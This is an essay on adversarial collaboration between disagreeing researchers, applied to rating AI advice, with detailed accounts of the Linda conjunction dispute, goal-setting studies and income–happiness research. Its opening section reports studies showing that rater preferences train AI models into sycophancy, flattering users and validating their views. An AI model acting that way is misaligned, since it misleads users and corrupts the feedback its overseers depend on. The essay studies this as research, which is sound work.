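# Adversarial collaboration between evaluators who disagree, and its use in rating AI advice

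## How a rater's prior view enters a rating of AI advice

In adversarial collaboration, people with opposing views work together under rules, tests and criteria they agree on beforehand. Psychologists have mostly used this method for disputes about experiments. It might also help with the newer problem of rating AI advice when the raters already disagree about what the right advice is.

Suppose a city council is considering a cap on rents and asks an AI system for a policy memo. The memo recommends rejecting the cap on the grounds that it would shrink the supply of rented housing. Two economists rate the memo out of 10. One, who has long thought that rent control does more harm than good, gives it an 8. The other, who thinks a well-designed cap protects tenants without reducing supply much, gives it a 4. The council rejects the cap, and five years later rents are up by a third. This doesn't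 show which rating was more accurate, because nobody can observe the same city over the same five years with the cap in place. The ratings therefore can't be checked against a known answer, as they could be for an algebra problem.

The gap between 8 and 4 may come partly from differences in expertise, and it probably comes partly from the economists' priors. A rater's prior is what they believed about the question before reading the advice, stated as a probability where possible ("80% sure that a cap cuts supply"). The prior-agreement effect is the amount by which a rater scores advice higher because its conclusion matches their prior.

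The effect of a rater's prior view is hard to measure. MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, reviews the ways to show that a judgement is biased. Comparing two raters shows that they differ, but not which one is biased, and both could be. Comparing their ratings with the truth would be better, but the rent memo has no answer key. The remaining option is an experiment that holds the quality of the advice fixed, changes its conclusion, and checks whether the scores change.

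### What raters reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score or compare a model's answers, and developers then train the model to give answers like those rated highly. If raters reward agreement, the model learns to agree, a tendency known as sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) traces sycophancy partly to this training. For example, a user who asks whether films are getting longer will probably get an affirming reply, and so will a user who asks whether they are getting shorter. OpenAI has acknowledged that some versions of its GPT-4o model were "overly flattering or agreeable", according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*.

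People seem to rate advice more highly when it agrees with them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a personal dispute taken from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took the writer's side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI model over eight turns. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the agreeable replies 0.46 to 0.90 points higher for quality, a rise of roughly 9 to 15%. They also trusted the agreeable model more. The forum's verdict provides a rough outside standard for the Reddit cases, and by that standard people preferred the worse advice.

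However, the disagreeing model in the live chat was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Some of the gap may therefore reflect a dislike of being told off. The study had no neutral condition to test this, because participants often took neutral replies as approval.

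Political disputes are closer to the rent memo than family quarrels are. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people talked with chatbots. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 people discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate their view, one instructed to question it, or one given no special instructions, while a control group chatted about cats and dogs. Later experiments added abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. People preferred the validating chatbots and saw them as unbiased, but saw the challenging ones as highly biased. This is a worse problem for a rating form than a simple preference for agreement, because a rater told to mark down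 bias may mark down disagreement instead.

The evidence nearest to the two economists comes from Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They asked 7,434 Americans for their positions on policy issues and then for ratings of AI answers on the same issues, 20 in all. Participants did not know which model had written an answer or what instructions it had. Some answers argued one side only; others had a short paragraph for each. Average approval, on a scale from 0 to 1, came out like this:

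| Answer | Raters on the conservative side of the issue | Raters on the liberal side of the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Gives both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Raters in the other camp therefore scored the same kind of answer lower by about a quarter of the scale. The scores for balanced answers are encouraging, but a council that has to vote yes or no needs a recommendation, and any recommendation will please one economist more than the other. Stray and colleagues also chose issues that depend on values rather than facts, and their main question was whether people approved of the answer. Rating an answer by how much one agrees with it is less obviously a mistake in that setting than it would be for a forecast of housing supply.

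### Four points of entry

The economists made at least four decisions to reach their ratings of 8 and 4. The ratings don't show these decisions, and a prior view can influence each of them.

1. The choice of criteria. One economist looks for effects on supply, the other for what happens to sitting tenants. Both are reasonable things to look for, and neither economist has to misread a word of the memo for the scores to come apart. A prior can also decide which faults a rater goes looking for. MacCoun describes a 1977 experiment by Mahoney, in which experts reviewed manuscripts with identical methods and different results. Reviewers who got unwelcome results were more likely to spot a typographical mistake that had slipped in by accident.

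2. The weights. A weight is how much one criterion counts towards the total score. Say the economists agree that the memo deserves 9 for its treatment of supply and 3 for its treatment of tenants. If one gives supply 80% of the weight, the total is 7.8. If the other gives it 20%, the total is 4.2. That is nearly the whole of their disagreement, without any dispute about the memo itself.

3. The score on each criterion. Masnick and Zimmerman, in *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, had 94 people state what they expected a study to find before reading about it, and those whose belief the study confirmed then rated its methodology more highly. A longer form does not cure this by itself. Stray and colleagues asked about approval, bias, fairness, how well the answer summarised the issue and whether it included the rater's view, and the answers to all five correlated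 strongly. On fairness, people gave an answer that argued only their own side almost the same mark as a balanced one.

4. What the result is taken to show. Both economists might accept a final score of 6, after which one treats the memo as a sound basis for the vote and the other decides that the form missed what matters. Explaining an unwelcome result as compatible with one's view, after having accepted the test as fair, is after-the-fact reinterpretation.

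In one older experiment, students' prior views affected both how they rated evidence and what they concluded from it. As MacCoun recounts, Lord and colleagues (1979) recruited 24 students who favoured the death penalty and 24 who opposed it, and gave each of them two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and one finding that they don't. One study compared different states, and the other compared the same states before and after they adopted the penalty. For half the students, the researchers swapped which method supported deterrence. Students gave the better rating to whichever method supported their own view. One supporter of the death penalty praised the "carefully selected group of states" in a comparison that favoured deterrence, while another supporter found "too many flaws in the picking of the states" when the same design went against it. After reading both studies,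 both groups held more extreme views than before.

### What the collaboration consists of

A pre-agreed rubric is the obvious remedy for problems with criteria and weights. It is a written list of criteria and scoring instructions, with weights if the sides can agree on them, that everyone accepts before anyone sees the advice. The rubric helps less with the scores, because a rater can still be generous or harsh on an agreed criterion, and it doesn't settle what the result shows. For that, the raters need registered predictions, which are forecasts of a result and of what it would mean, recorded before the data exist.

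In an adversarial collaboration, people with opposing views look for a crux, a question whose answer would change a participant's mind about the main dispute, and design a test of it that both sides accept. They are called adversaries only because they disagree. Often a neutral arbiter whom both sides trust keeps the records, settles procedural disputes and in many cases controls the data. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote a protocol for the procedure.

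Several familiar practices resemble adversarial collaboration but don't require both sides to agree on a test in advance. A team that preregisters files its hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, as Cheng and colleagues did. This commits the team, but a critic who had no say in the test can still reject it afterwards. In a debate before a judge (including AI debate, where models argue opposite answers), the sides do not have to agree on any criterion, and the outcome depends on the judge, who also has a prior view. Critique and reply, the usual form of dispute in journals, starts after the results are out, when each side already knows which objections would help its case.

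### When favouring agreeable advice is rational

The prior-agreement effect, treated above as a fault, may not be one. In a 1993 paper, Koehler found the effect and then argued that it could be defensible. In one study, as MacCoun reports, Koehler gave people weak or strong beliefs about fictitious issues and then showed them research of high or low quality. They rated research more favourably when it fitted their belief, and the effect was larger when the belief was strong. A second study tested experts on opposite sides of the dispute over extrasensory perception. According to *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), a blog post on the paper, Koehler sent materials to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, of whom 38% and 30% replied, respectively. Both groups favoured the experiment that agreed with them. The sceptics did so somewhat more, but the difference was only marginally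 significant.

The defence is that a surprising result is itself some evidence of a bad study. A thermometer that reads 40°C in a snowstorm is probably broken, and nobody needs to open it up to think so. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, makes this exact. Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, write it as

P(h|e) = P(h) × P(e|h) / P(e)

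where h is a hypothesis and e the evidence. Here h is "this study is good" and e is what the study found.

Suppose half of all studies are good. Good studies report the truth 90% of the time, and bad ones 50%. A reader is 90% sure that rent control cuts supply. For this reader, the chance that a good study supports the claim is 0.82, which is the chance that the claim is true and the study is right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) plus the chance that the claim is false and the study is wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). A bad study supports the claim half the time, whether or not it is true. Good and bad studies are equally common, so the chance that a supporting study is good is 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.50), or 62%. For a contrary study, it is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.50), or 26%.

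A reader who is 90% sure of the opposite gets the reverse result, a 26% chance that the study supporting the claim is good and a 62% chance that the study against it is. Two careful people with the same knowledge of research methods can therefore disagree about whether a study is probably good without either making an error. Hahn and Harris argue that most research on motivated reasoning relies on experimenters' intuitions about what should not affect a judgement and has not established bias. On that view, the experiments with students and experts show that the prior-agreement effect exists, but not that it is irrational.

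One limit of this defence is double counting. In the example, a contrary study should bring the confident reader down from 90% to 79%. But suppose the reader first uses their prior belief to mark the study down to a 26% chance of being good, and then treats that mark as if it had come from inspecting the methods. The reader now stops at 85%, having discounted the study twice for the same reason. Lord and colleagues made a similar complaint. They accepted that their students judged the studies in the light of prior belief, but objected to the students' "readiness to use evidence to bolster the very theory or belief" that had coloured the judgement. A council that receives the second economist's 4 runs the same risk if it treats the whole rating as new information about the memo, because part of the rating reflects the economist's known opinion of rent control.

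The argument also assumes that the memo's conclusion does not depend on who is asking. If a sycophantic model infers from the request which answer the reader wants and always gives it, good and bad memos will agree with the reader equally often. Agreement is then no evidence of quality, and the 62% drops back to 50%.

A shared rubric asks both economists to set the inference aside and score each criterion as they would if work of the same quality had led to the opposite recommendation. This discards useful information. Suppose each reader in the example sorts studies by conclusion alone, calling those they agree with good and the others bad. The reader whose prior is correct will sort 70% of them correctly, and asking that reader to ignore the conclusion wastes that ability. A tidy, well-sourced memo may also score highly on a rubric even though any expert would recognise its recommendation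 as absurd.

But the reader whose prior is wrong will sort only 30% correctly, so the two together average 50%, the same as chance. Where an answer key exists, a track record can show whose prior deserves trust, and it would be foolish to ignore it. The rent memo has no such record, so the council would be choosing between the 70% economist and the 30% economist without knowing which was which. The rubric gives the council two scores that are at least meant to measure the same thing. Each economist can also write down a prior as a probability before reading the memo, and the council can look at it separately from the score.

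## Kahneman and Hertwig on the Linda problem

Kahneman's protocol took its published form after an argument with the psychologist Ralph Hertwig about how people read the word "and". The argument began with the Linda problem, which Tversky and Kahneman gave to students in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students ranked eight statements about her by probability. Most thought she was more likely to be both a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller.

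That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The conjunction rule puts it generally:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

A conjunction effect occurs when people judge a combination to be more likely than one of its parts. Tversky and Kahneman attributed it to people judging probability by resemblance, a shortcut they called the representativeness heuristic. They asked 88 other students how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each group, and 85% ranked feminists first, feminist bank tellers second and bank tellers last. That order is reasonable for resemblance, but it is a mistake to use it for probability.

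### The dispute about "and"

Hertwig and other psychologists argued that such errors shrink or vanish when people estimate counts instead of probabilities ("how many of 200 women like Linda are bank tellers?"). Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that this reduced the errors only when the same person estimated both categories and could notice that one contained the other. When one group estimated "bank tellers" and another estimated "bank tellers and active feminists", the second group still gave the higher number.

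Hertwig objected that "and" has two meanings. Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party is inviting everyone who is either (the union of the two groups), not just the colleagues who are also friends (the intersection). Suppose that of 100 women like Linda, 10 are bank tellers, 60 are feminists and 5 are both. The union is then 65, so a reader who takes "bank tellers and active feminists" as a union and answers 65 has made no error.

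Hertwig had unpublished data from Munich to support this, from groups of 30 students. On average, the students estimated that 132 out of 1,000 women were bank tellers and 337 were "bank tellers and active feminists", but only 125 were "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement". Nearly a third of the students who judged the "and" phrase asked the experimenter what it meant.

Kahneman accepted that "and" could be ambiguous but didn't believe that people had misread it in his study. He thought the "who are" wording removed the conjunction effect for a different reason, by pointing people strongly towards the intersection. Because both men expected no effect with "who are", that wording couldn't be used to test one theory against the other.

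Kahneman and Hertwig needed a phrase for which they predicted different results, and Hertwig suggested "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". This is awkward English but hard to read as a union. Hertwig predicted that the conjunction effect would disappear with "and are". Kahneman accepted the phrase and predicted that the effect would remain. He also proposed "feminist bank tellers", which has no "and", and predicted an effect there too. Barbara Mellers, a psychologist whom both trusted, served as arbiter and collected the data. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman published the results of three experiments in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001).

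### Three experiments

Participants read about Linda and estimated how many of 100 people like her fitted a description, which differed between groups. They did the same for James, a rebellious college dropout from a bohemian family, for whom "artists" was the likely category and "Republicans" the unlikely one.

In the first experiment, with an average of 108 Ohio State students per group, participants also estimated one unrelated category, called a filler item ("high school teachers" for Linda). The second experiment, with an average of 96 per group, had no fillers. The third used Berkeley students, about 40 per group, who got five fillers and ranked all six categories before estimating any of them. The average estimates were:

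| Description | Experiment 1 (one filler) | Experiment 2 (no fillers) | Experiment 3 (five fillers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linda: bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Linda: "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Linda: "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| James: Republicans | 28.9 | 19.8 | 12.7 |
| James: "and" | 33.1 | 42.7 | 22.9 |
| James: "and are" | 32.0 | 20.0 | 21.4 |

For Linda, the results of the first experiment favored Kahneman. "And are" scored as high as "and", and both scored well above "bank tellers". "Feminist bank tellers" also produced an effect (32.3), as did "bank tellers who are feminists" (34.6), the latter contrary to both men's predictions. The results for James were puzzling because none of the phrases produced an effect, not even "and".

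Kahneman could reasonably have claimed victory at that point, but they had agreed that each side could have one further study. Hertwig used his to remove the fillers. The filler for James had been "unemployed", which drew an average estimate of 55.3, higher than the 41.0 for "artists", and such a large filler seemed to reduce the differences between the other estimates. Without fillers, the effect disappeared when the wording was "and are" but remained when it was "and", as Hertwig had originally predicted. A third character, Bill, showed the same pattern.

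Kahneman then suspected that people read a description analytically when they judge it alone but rely on resemblance when they compare several. In his study, he added the five fillers and the ranking task. The effect reappeared with both phrases, for Linda and for James.

Kahneman and Hertwig each designed a follow-up study, and each study's results favoured the man who designed it. They had agreed in advance on the disputed phrase, the predictions for it and the number of extra studies, but none of them had anticipated that the two phrases would give similar results with fillers and different results without them. People negotiating a rubric could easily miss something similar. Two economists might spend days on how much weight to give harm to tenants and never discuss whether raters should see one memo alone or several side by side.

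### How each side read the results

Kahneman and Hertwig agreed on part of the explanation, which is that fillers lead people to compare categories and that comparison makes a conjunction effect more likely. In the first experiment, about two thirds of participants gave estimates for the target and the filler that added up to exactly 100, without being told to. In Munich only a third did. This difference may be why "who are" produced an effect in Ohio and not in Munich.

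Kahneman and Hertwig disagreed about how to interpret the comparison. Hertwig pointed out that between the second and third experiments the estimate for "bank tellers" fell from 21.4 to 14.3, while the estimate for "and are" hardly changed. On this reading, the fillers restored the effect by lowering the estimate for the single category, and a researcher can make the effect appear or disappear by choosing different fillers. Hertwig conceded that ambiguity seemed to matter less in the first and third experiments, but he still thought it explained the second one well and that it was too early to rule it out elsewhere.

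Kahneman wrote that the first and third experiments had "conclusively rejected" the ambiguity hypothesis. He called the second "a complete surprise", but saw no reason to attribute its result to misreading, because misreading had played no part in the other two. He proposed instead that focusing on a single item makes people think deliberately enough to notice what "and are" implies.

"Conclusively" is a bit strong, because the third experiment could have missed a gap as large as the 8.6 found in the second. It found a gap of 3.6 between "and" and "and are" for Linda, but with groups of 40 the margin of error was about 9 in either direction. The first experiment is better evidence against Hertwig because its groups were larger and the gap was close to zero. The James figures also support Kahneman, since the gap shrank from 22.7 in the second experiment to 1.5 in the third.

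Kahneman described his reinterpretation of the second experiment as "admittedly post hoc", but it is more respectable than most because he attached new predictions to it. If he was right, giving people a distracting mental task should bring the error back even without fillers, and having them read the items aloud should reduce it even with fillers.

The results for the "and are" wording, which had looked like a crux, depended on the fillers. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one cause of the effect, and Kahneman accepted that people sometimes override the resemblance shortcut. Both kept their main positions and reported that they still disagreed about the theory.

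The dispute continued without an arbiter. Kahneman had suggested asking people how they read "and" by having them shade a diagram of two overlapping circles. Hertwig, Benz and Krauss (2008) ran that test in *The conjunction fallacy and the many meanings of and*. Of 59 people who judged "bank tellers and active feminists", 14 shaded the union, and their average estimate was 59.1. The other 45 shaded the intersection and averaged 10.2, not significantly more than the 7.1 for "bank tellers" alone.

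This is a good result for Hertwig on a test his opponent had proposed. One weakness is that people shaded the diagram after giving their estimate, so someone who had just written 60 had a reason to shade the larger area. When a reviewer raised a version of this worry, Hertwig and colleagues replied that each person had judged only one category and so had no mistake to cover up. That rules out hiding an error, but people might still have wanted the drawing to match the number. The argument then returned to critique and reply, with Tentori and Crupi (2011), in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*, reporting two experiments that used the same kind of check and contradicted Hertwig's results.

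### The eight rules

Kahneman first developed the protocol around an earlier collaboration on regret. He did not know that Latham, Erez and Locke had settled a dispute about goal setting in a similar way in 1988. Mellers and colleagues revised the protocol after their own mishaps, so the published version partly lists things they wished they had done. Kahneman explained some of the reasoning behind it in a 2022 lecture, *Adversarial Collaboration*, and the course of the Linda dispute explains much of the rest.

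1. Before writing a critique, consider proposing joint research, with an arbiter if the theories or laboratory methods are far apart. Kahneman thought most published critiques were useless because the critic caricatures a position and then attacks its weakest argument. He and Hertwig needed an arbiter because both "really wanted to win" and neither entirely trusted the other.

2. Agree on the details of a first study. Each side names results that would change its mind at least somewhat, and says how it would interpret results that go against its theory. The arbiter records all this, because people later disagree about what they predicted. Kahneman's comment on working with Hertwig was that "a lot of notetaking is necessary".

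3. If the sides disagree about unpublished data, include a replication in the first study. Hertwig's Munich finding on "who are" was unpublished, and it didn't hold up for Linda in the first experiment. Without a new test, the two men would have gone on arguing from different facts.

4. Accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and let each side propose another. Whoever dislikes the result will think of an objection, and the objection may be a good one. A second study turns it into something both sides can check. Kahneman and Hertwig's limit of one each also meant that the process had an end, since, as they admitted, they could easily have imagined more experiments.

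5. Commit to a joint article. The arbiter can write up the background, the results and the agreed conclusions, and the adversaries add separate discussions if they still disagree, at a length fixed beforehand. Nobody then has to sign an interpretation they reject, and nobody can bury the results under a long rebuttal.

6. Leave the data with the arbiter, who may publish with only one of the adversaries if the other stops cooperating. Otherwise the side that did badly could block publication by walking away. The article has to tell readers if this happens.

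7. Work quickly, to agreed deadlines. Delay gives people time to fall out, and the collaboration with Hertwig took a long time and was at times "quite unpleasant".

8. Give the arbiter the casting vote on where to publish, and warn editors that requests for major revisions may be impossible to meet. The text of a joint article is a negotiated settlement, and a referee who wants the argument rewritten is asking the adversaries to negotiate it again.

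Most of this would also work for rating a policy memo. A council could easily have a clerk hold the economists' registered predictions and scores. The fourth rule is harder to apply, because no follow-up study can show what rents would have been under the other policy.

### The "15 IQ point" effect

Kahneman's low expectations of a first study went back to a disagreement with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, some 40 years before the lecture. They were running experiments together on visual perception and disagreed about the role of attention. With a conference coming up in November, Kahneman suggested settling the question by experiment.

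Kahneman would design a study and get Treisman to agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory. The result would come out as he expected, and within minutes she would find a plausible reason why it was entirely compatible with her view. Kahneman joked that people gain 15 IQ points at such moments. This happened several times, until Treisman got exasperated and designed a test of his theory. He accepted the test, the result came out as she expected, and he too found a way to explain it. They took another eight years to publish a paper on the work.

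Kahneman didn't think either of them had been dishonest. People normally reason forwards, from what they believe to what should follow. When an opponent proposes a serious test, your theory can produce the opponent's predicted result only with an extra assumption that is hard to find. The opponent's theory does predict the result, so you lazily agree that it would count against you. Once the result is in, you can work backwards from it, and you only need a slightly altered theory that explains it.

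Suppose the economist who favours rent control agrees that a fall in building permits after another city caps rents would count against caps. Permits then fall, but the economist notices that interest rates rose in the same year and concludes that the comparison was never fair. To the economist, this feels like spotting a flaw in the test, and the only mistake they will admit is agreeing to it.

This limits what the second rule can achieve. Adversaries who say in advance how they would interpret an unwelcome result are trying to find the extra assumption early, but on Kahneman's account they will usually fail. The fourth rule is meant for those cases. Registered predictions can't prevent reinterpretation either, but they let others see that a participant once accepted the test.

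Objections raised after an experiment sometimes identify a real flaw that nobody saw beforehand. Hertwig's complaint about fillers after the first Linda experiment could have passed for an excuse, but the second experiment came out as he had hoped. The third experiment supported Kahneman's objection to the second equally well. A useful way to judge such an objection is to see whether it predicts anything new, and then check the prediction.

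Kahneman drew a gloomier lesson, that people "simply don't change their minds about anything that matters", and he included himself. He publicly retracted a chapter of *Thinking, Fast and Slow* after researchers discredited the studies behind it, then noticed that his view of how the mind works hadn't changed at all. His claim is too strong as a general rule, since the goal-setting dispute ended in agreement, but it still seems sensible to plan for people not changing their minds.

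People can also agree on criteria without changing their minds. Kahneman's most satisfying collaboration was with Gary Klein, who admired the intuition of experts such as firefighters and nurses, while Kahneman distrusted it. They ran no joint experiment, but over about six years they worked out when expert intuition deserves trust. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) settled on a regular environment, long practice, and fast, clear feedback. The paper's subtitle was "A Failure to Disagree", which Klein later called "somewhat misleading because we disagreed all the time" in *Conversations With Kahneman*.

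Intuitive ratings of the rent memo do poorly on those criteria, because feedback on a rent cap takes years and is never clear. Kahneman and Klein also thought long-term political forecasts were close to hopeless. An experienced economist's sense that a memo is sound may therefore be less reliable than it seems, at least where it rests on a forecast.

### Why it may help for both sides to be wrong

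Kahneman took part in three collaborations that involved new experiments: the one on regret, the one with Hertwig, and one with a group of British economists. All three ended in what he called "messy and incoherent results", with wrong predictions on both sides. This disappointed him at first, but he later decided that such an outcome was both likely and desirable.

Kahneman argued that bias enters when researchers choose what to test. They have a feel for which experiments will work out and pick those, so the published evidence can end up lopsided even if nobody hides a result. An adversary has the opposite incentive and pushes for experiments that could embarrass the researcher, where the researcher's theory doesn't rule out an awkward result. Joint work therefore exposes weaknesses that each side would have avoided testing on its own. Since neither side is likely to concede, Kahneman thought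 "it may be optimal for both of them to be wrong".

Someone who had read only the second Linda experiment would have concluded that Hertwig was right, and someone who had read only the third would have sided with Kahneman. An opponent could similarly help with a rubric for the rent memo by proposing criteria that the economist drafting the rubric would have left out.

Another explanation for messy results is that some are flukes. An unexpected pattern may be a discovery, or it may disappear when someone repeats the study with more people.

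### The 2021 replication

Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the study with 1,032 people recruited online, about 258 per group. They preregistered their replication and tested both sides' predictions. They left out the fillers, so the closest comparison is with the second experiment, which had favoured Hertwig.

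For Linda, the average estimates were 9.87 for "bank tellers", 18.8 for "and" and 19.55 for "and are". Both phrases produced a conjunction effect, with no meaningful difference between them. Kahneman had predicted this result, which goes against the idea that people were misreading "and".

It also goes against Kahneman's later suggestion that people who judge a single item in isolation think carefully enough to get "and are" right. These participants got it wrong even though they judged only one item. They were online workers rather than Ohio State students, which might matter, but the simplest reading is that the surprising result of the second experiment, which both men had worked hard to explain, wasn't very robust.

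The results for James were different again. The averages were 18.38 for "Republicans", 15.19 for "and" and 15.55 for "and are", so neither phrase produced a conjunction effect. The average of 42.7 for "and" in the second experiment, the most striking number on Hertwig's side, did not recur. The result doesn't help Kahneman much either, since he needs at least some effect to explain. Chandrashekar and colleagues call it a likely failed replication. They suggest that James may not seem enough like an artist, since participants estimated that 36.2 of 100 people like James were artists, compared with 58.43 feminists among 100 people like Linda.

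Kahneman had argued that every replication should be an adversarial collaboration. Neither he nor Hertwig co-authored this replication, so both could still object to its online sample.

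## Two disputes that were settled, on goal setting and on income

When Kahneman and his co-authors published their protocol in July 2001, they called it "a new method for resolving scientific debate". Four months later, in *Erratum*, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) reported that the psychologist Edwin Locke had written to tell them that the method, "though good, is not new". In 1988 Locke had mediated a collaboration of the same kind between Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, which ended with an explanation both sides accepted.

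### Whether people should help to set their own goals

Latham and Erez both studied the effects of giving people at work a specific, difficult target. Latham had found that letting people help choose the target made little difference to their commitment (how determined they were to reach it) or their performance. Erez had found that it improved both. Both had experiments supporting their findings, so a manager deciding whether to hold a meeting about the target or simply announce it could have found good evidence for either choice.

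Latham and Erez went through each other's studies, according to *It Was Science at Its Best*, Christopher Castille's retrospective for the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology. Then, with Locke present, they listed five differences in procedure that might explain the results.

1. The task. Latham's participants did work that mattered, including real jobs, while Erez's did exercises such as simulated scheduling. Latham suspected that participation helps more when people have no other reason to care.

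2. Group discussion. Erez's participants discussed goals in groups of five or six. Latham's dealt one to one with a supervisor or experimenter.

3. The instructions. Latham's experimenters thanked people, told them who the work was for and described the goal as "difficult but attainable". Erez's experimenters named a score and a time limit.

4. Earlier goals. Half of Erez's participants had already set a goal of their own before the experiment gave them another one, and they may have resented the change.

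5. Culture. Erez worked in Israel, which is a more collectivist society than the United States and Canada, where Latham worked.

Published articles leave out much of the procedure, and some of these differences came to light only because the two were talking. They later added three more differences, all features of Erez's studies. Erez used a two-phase design to vary how hard the goal was, and told people they could reject a goal they disagreed with. Erez also gave instructions meant to raise people's confidence that they could do the task, but only to those who helped set the goal. That last difference is a serious flaw, because any benefit could have come from the confidence rather than the participation.

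Latham and Erez then designed experiments to test the list. They planned two, agreed to run two more if necessary, and ended up running all four. Research assistants handled the sessions. Most of the candidate explanations failed. The importance of the task, group discussion, cultural values and the two-phase design had little or no effect. Goal difficulty, earlier goals, the confidence instructions and permission to reject a goal changed people's commitment but not their performance.

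The remaining possible explanation was the wording of the instructions. When an experimenter assigned a goal in a friendly way and gave a reason for it, which the three researchers called "tell and sell", it worked as well as a goal that people had helped to set. Erez had compared participation with a curt order, while Latham had compared it with a polite, reasoned request, so both sets of results could be valid.

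The three didn't agree on everything, and each wrote a separate commentary at the end of the article. They also reported the mistakes their experimenters had made, which is rare in a journal. Locke remarked on how many procedural differences there could be between people supposedly studying the same thing.

Locke's job as mediator differed from the one Mellers had in the Linda dispute. He helped Latham and Erez compare how they had run their experiments, a step that isn't in Kahneman's eight rules. Those rules start with what each theory predicts. Starting with a comparison of methods, as Latham and Erez did, seems better suited to people whose results conflict. It might also have helped Kahneman and Hertwig, who discovered only after their first experiment that the filler items mattered.

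### Whether happiness levels off with income

Kahneman was later a party to a dispute much more like this one. In *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, Kahneman and Deaton (2010) analysed more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey of Americans. The survey asked yes-or-no questions about the previous day, such as whether the person had felt happy, or worried, for a lot of it. Average emotional well-being rose with income up to about $75,000 a year, then stopped rising. That much-quoted figure was the midpoint of the survey's $60,000 to $90,000 income bracket.

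Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found no such plateau. He used a smartphone app to ask 33,391 employed American adults "How do you feel right now?" at random moments, and collected 1.7 million answers on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". Well-being rose in a straight line with the logarithm of income, so every doubling of income went with the same small gain, about 0.08 standard deviations. The slope was 0.109 for incomes up to $80,000 and 0.110 above.

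Killingsworth thought the earlier result was different because someone who has already answered "yes" to a question about happiness can't report being happier still. In the studies that had found a plateau, well over 80% of higher earners' answers about positive feelings were at the top of the scale, compared with 5.5% of all answers in his own data.

Kahneman and Killingsworth assumed that both findings were valid and looked for a way both could be true, with Mellers again as the neutral party. They did this rather than exchange critiques, although Kahneman could have objected that people who download a happiness app are not a representative sample, as Killingsworth had conceded. In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) report that they first agreed that both studies had tried to measure the same thing. They also agreed that the app was the better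 instrument, so Kahneman accepted the straight line, and that the plateau was solid enough that it should appear somewhere in Killingsworth's data.

They guessed that it would appear among unhappy people. An unhappy minority would become less miserable as income rose to a certain point and then get no further benefit, while everyone else would keep getting happier.

To test this, they first fixed where the flattening should begin. The top of the old bracket, $90,000, came to $97,000 after inflation, so they split the data at $100,000. They then used quantile regression, which follows a chosen rank instead of the average. The line for the 15th percentile, for instance, shows the happiness of someone who is happier than 15% of the people with a similar income. The slopes at the lower end, in points on a 100-point scale for each unit of log income, were as follows:

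| Rank in happiness | Slope up to $100,000 | Slope above $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile (least happy) | 2.34 | 0.25 |
| 15th percentile | 1.90 | 0.34 |
| 20th percentile | 1.84 | 0.62 |
| 25th percentile | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| 35th percentile | 1.26 | 1.21 |

At the 15th percentile, a doubling of income went with a gain of about 1.3 points below $100,000 and 0.2 points above it. By the 35th percentile, the slope hardly changed at $100,000. At the 85th, the slope got steeper above $100,000, which none of the three had expected. The evidence for this steepening (p = 0.023) is weaker than the evidence for flattening at the 15th percentile (p = 0.0002), and it would not survive a standard correction for testing five percentiles.

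Killingsworth had looked only at averages, in which the flattening at the bottom and the steepening at the top roughly cancel out. Kahneman and Deaton had used yes-or-no questions that could identify unhappy people but couldn't distinguish the fairly happy from the very happy. Killingsworth and colleagues compare these questions to a dementia test that almost every healthy person passes, so it can't rank them by intelligence. Kahneman and Deaton had found a real plateau among the least happy 15 to 20%, but they wrongly extended it to everybody.

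Kahneman therefore conceded in print that a well-known claim of his was too broad, a year after telling an audience that people don't change their minds about anything that matters. It probably helped that he could keep the finding and only had to narrow its scope. Killingsworth's straight line also still held as a description of the average.

### What the income agreement left open

Deaton took no part in the collaboration, and the article includes a note that readers should not assume he endorses its conclusions. Kahneman and Killingsworth settled the dispute between themselves, but their agreement doesn't commit anyone else.

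The three also collected no new data. They had the hypothesis early, but the analysis went through many versions over a long time and Killingsworth already knew the dataset well, so their evidence is weaker than a registered prediction. Killingsworth and colleagues themselves credit luck for how closely the two studies matched. Latham and Erez tested their explanation in new experiments, so their settlement is the firmer of the two.

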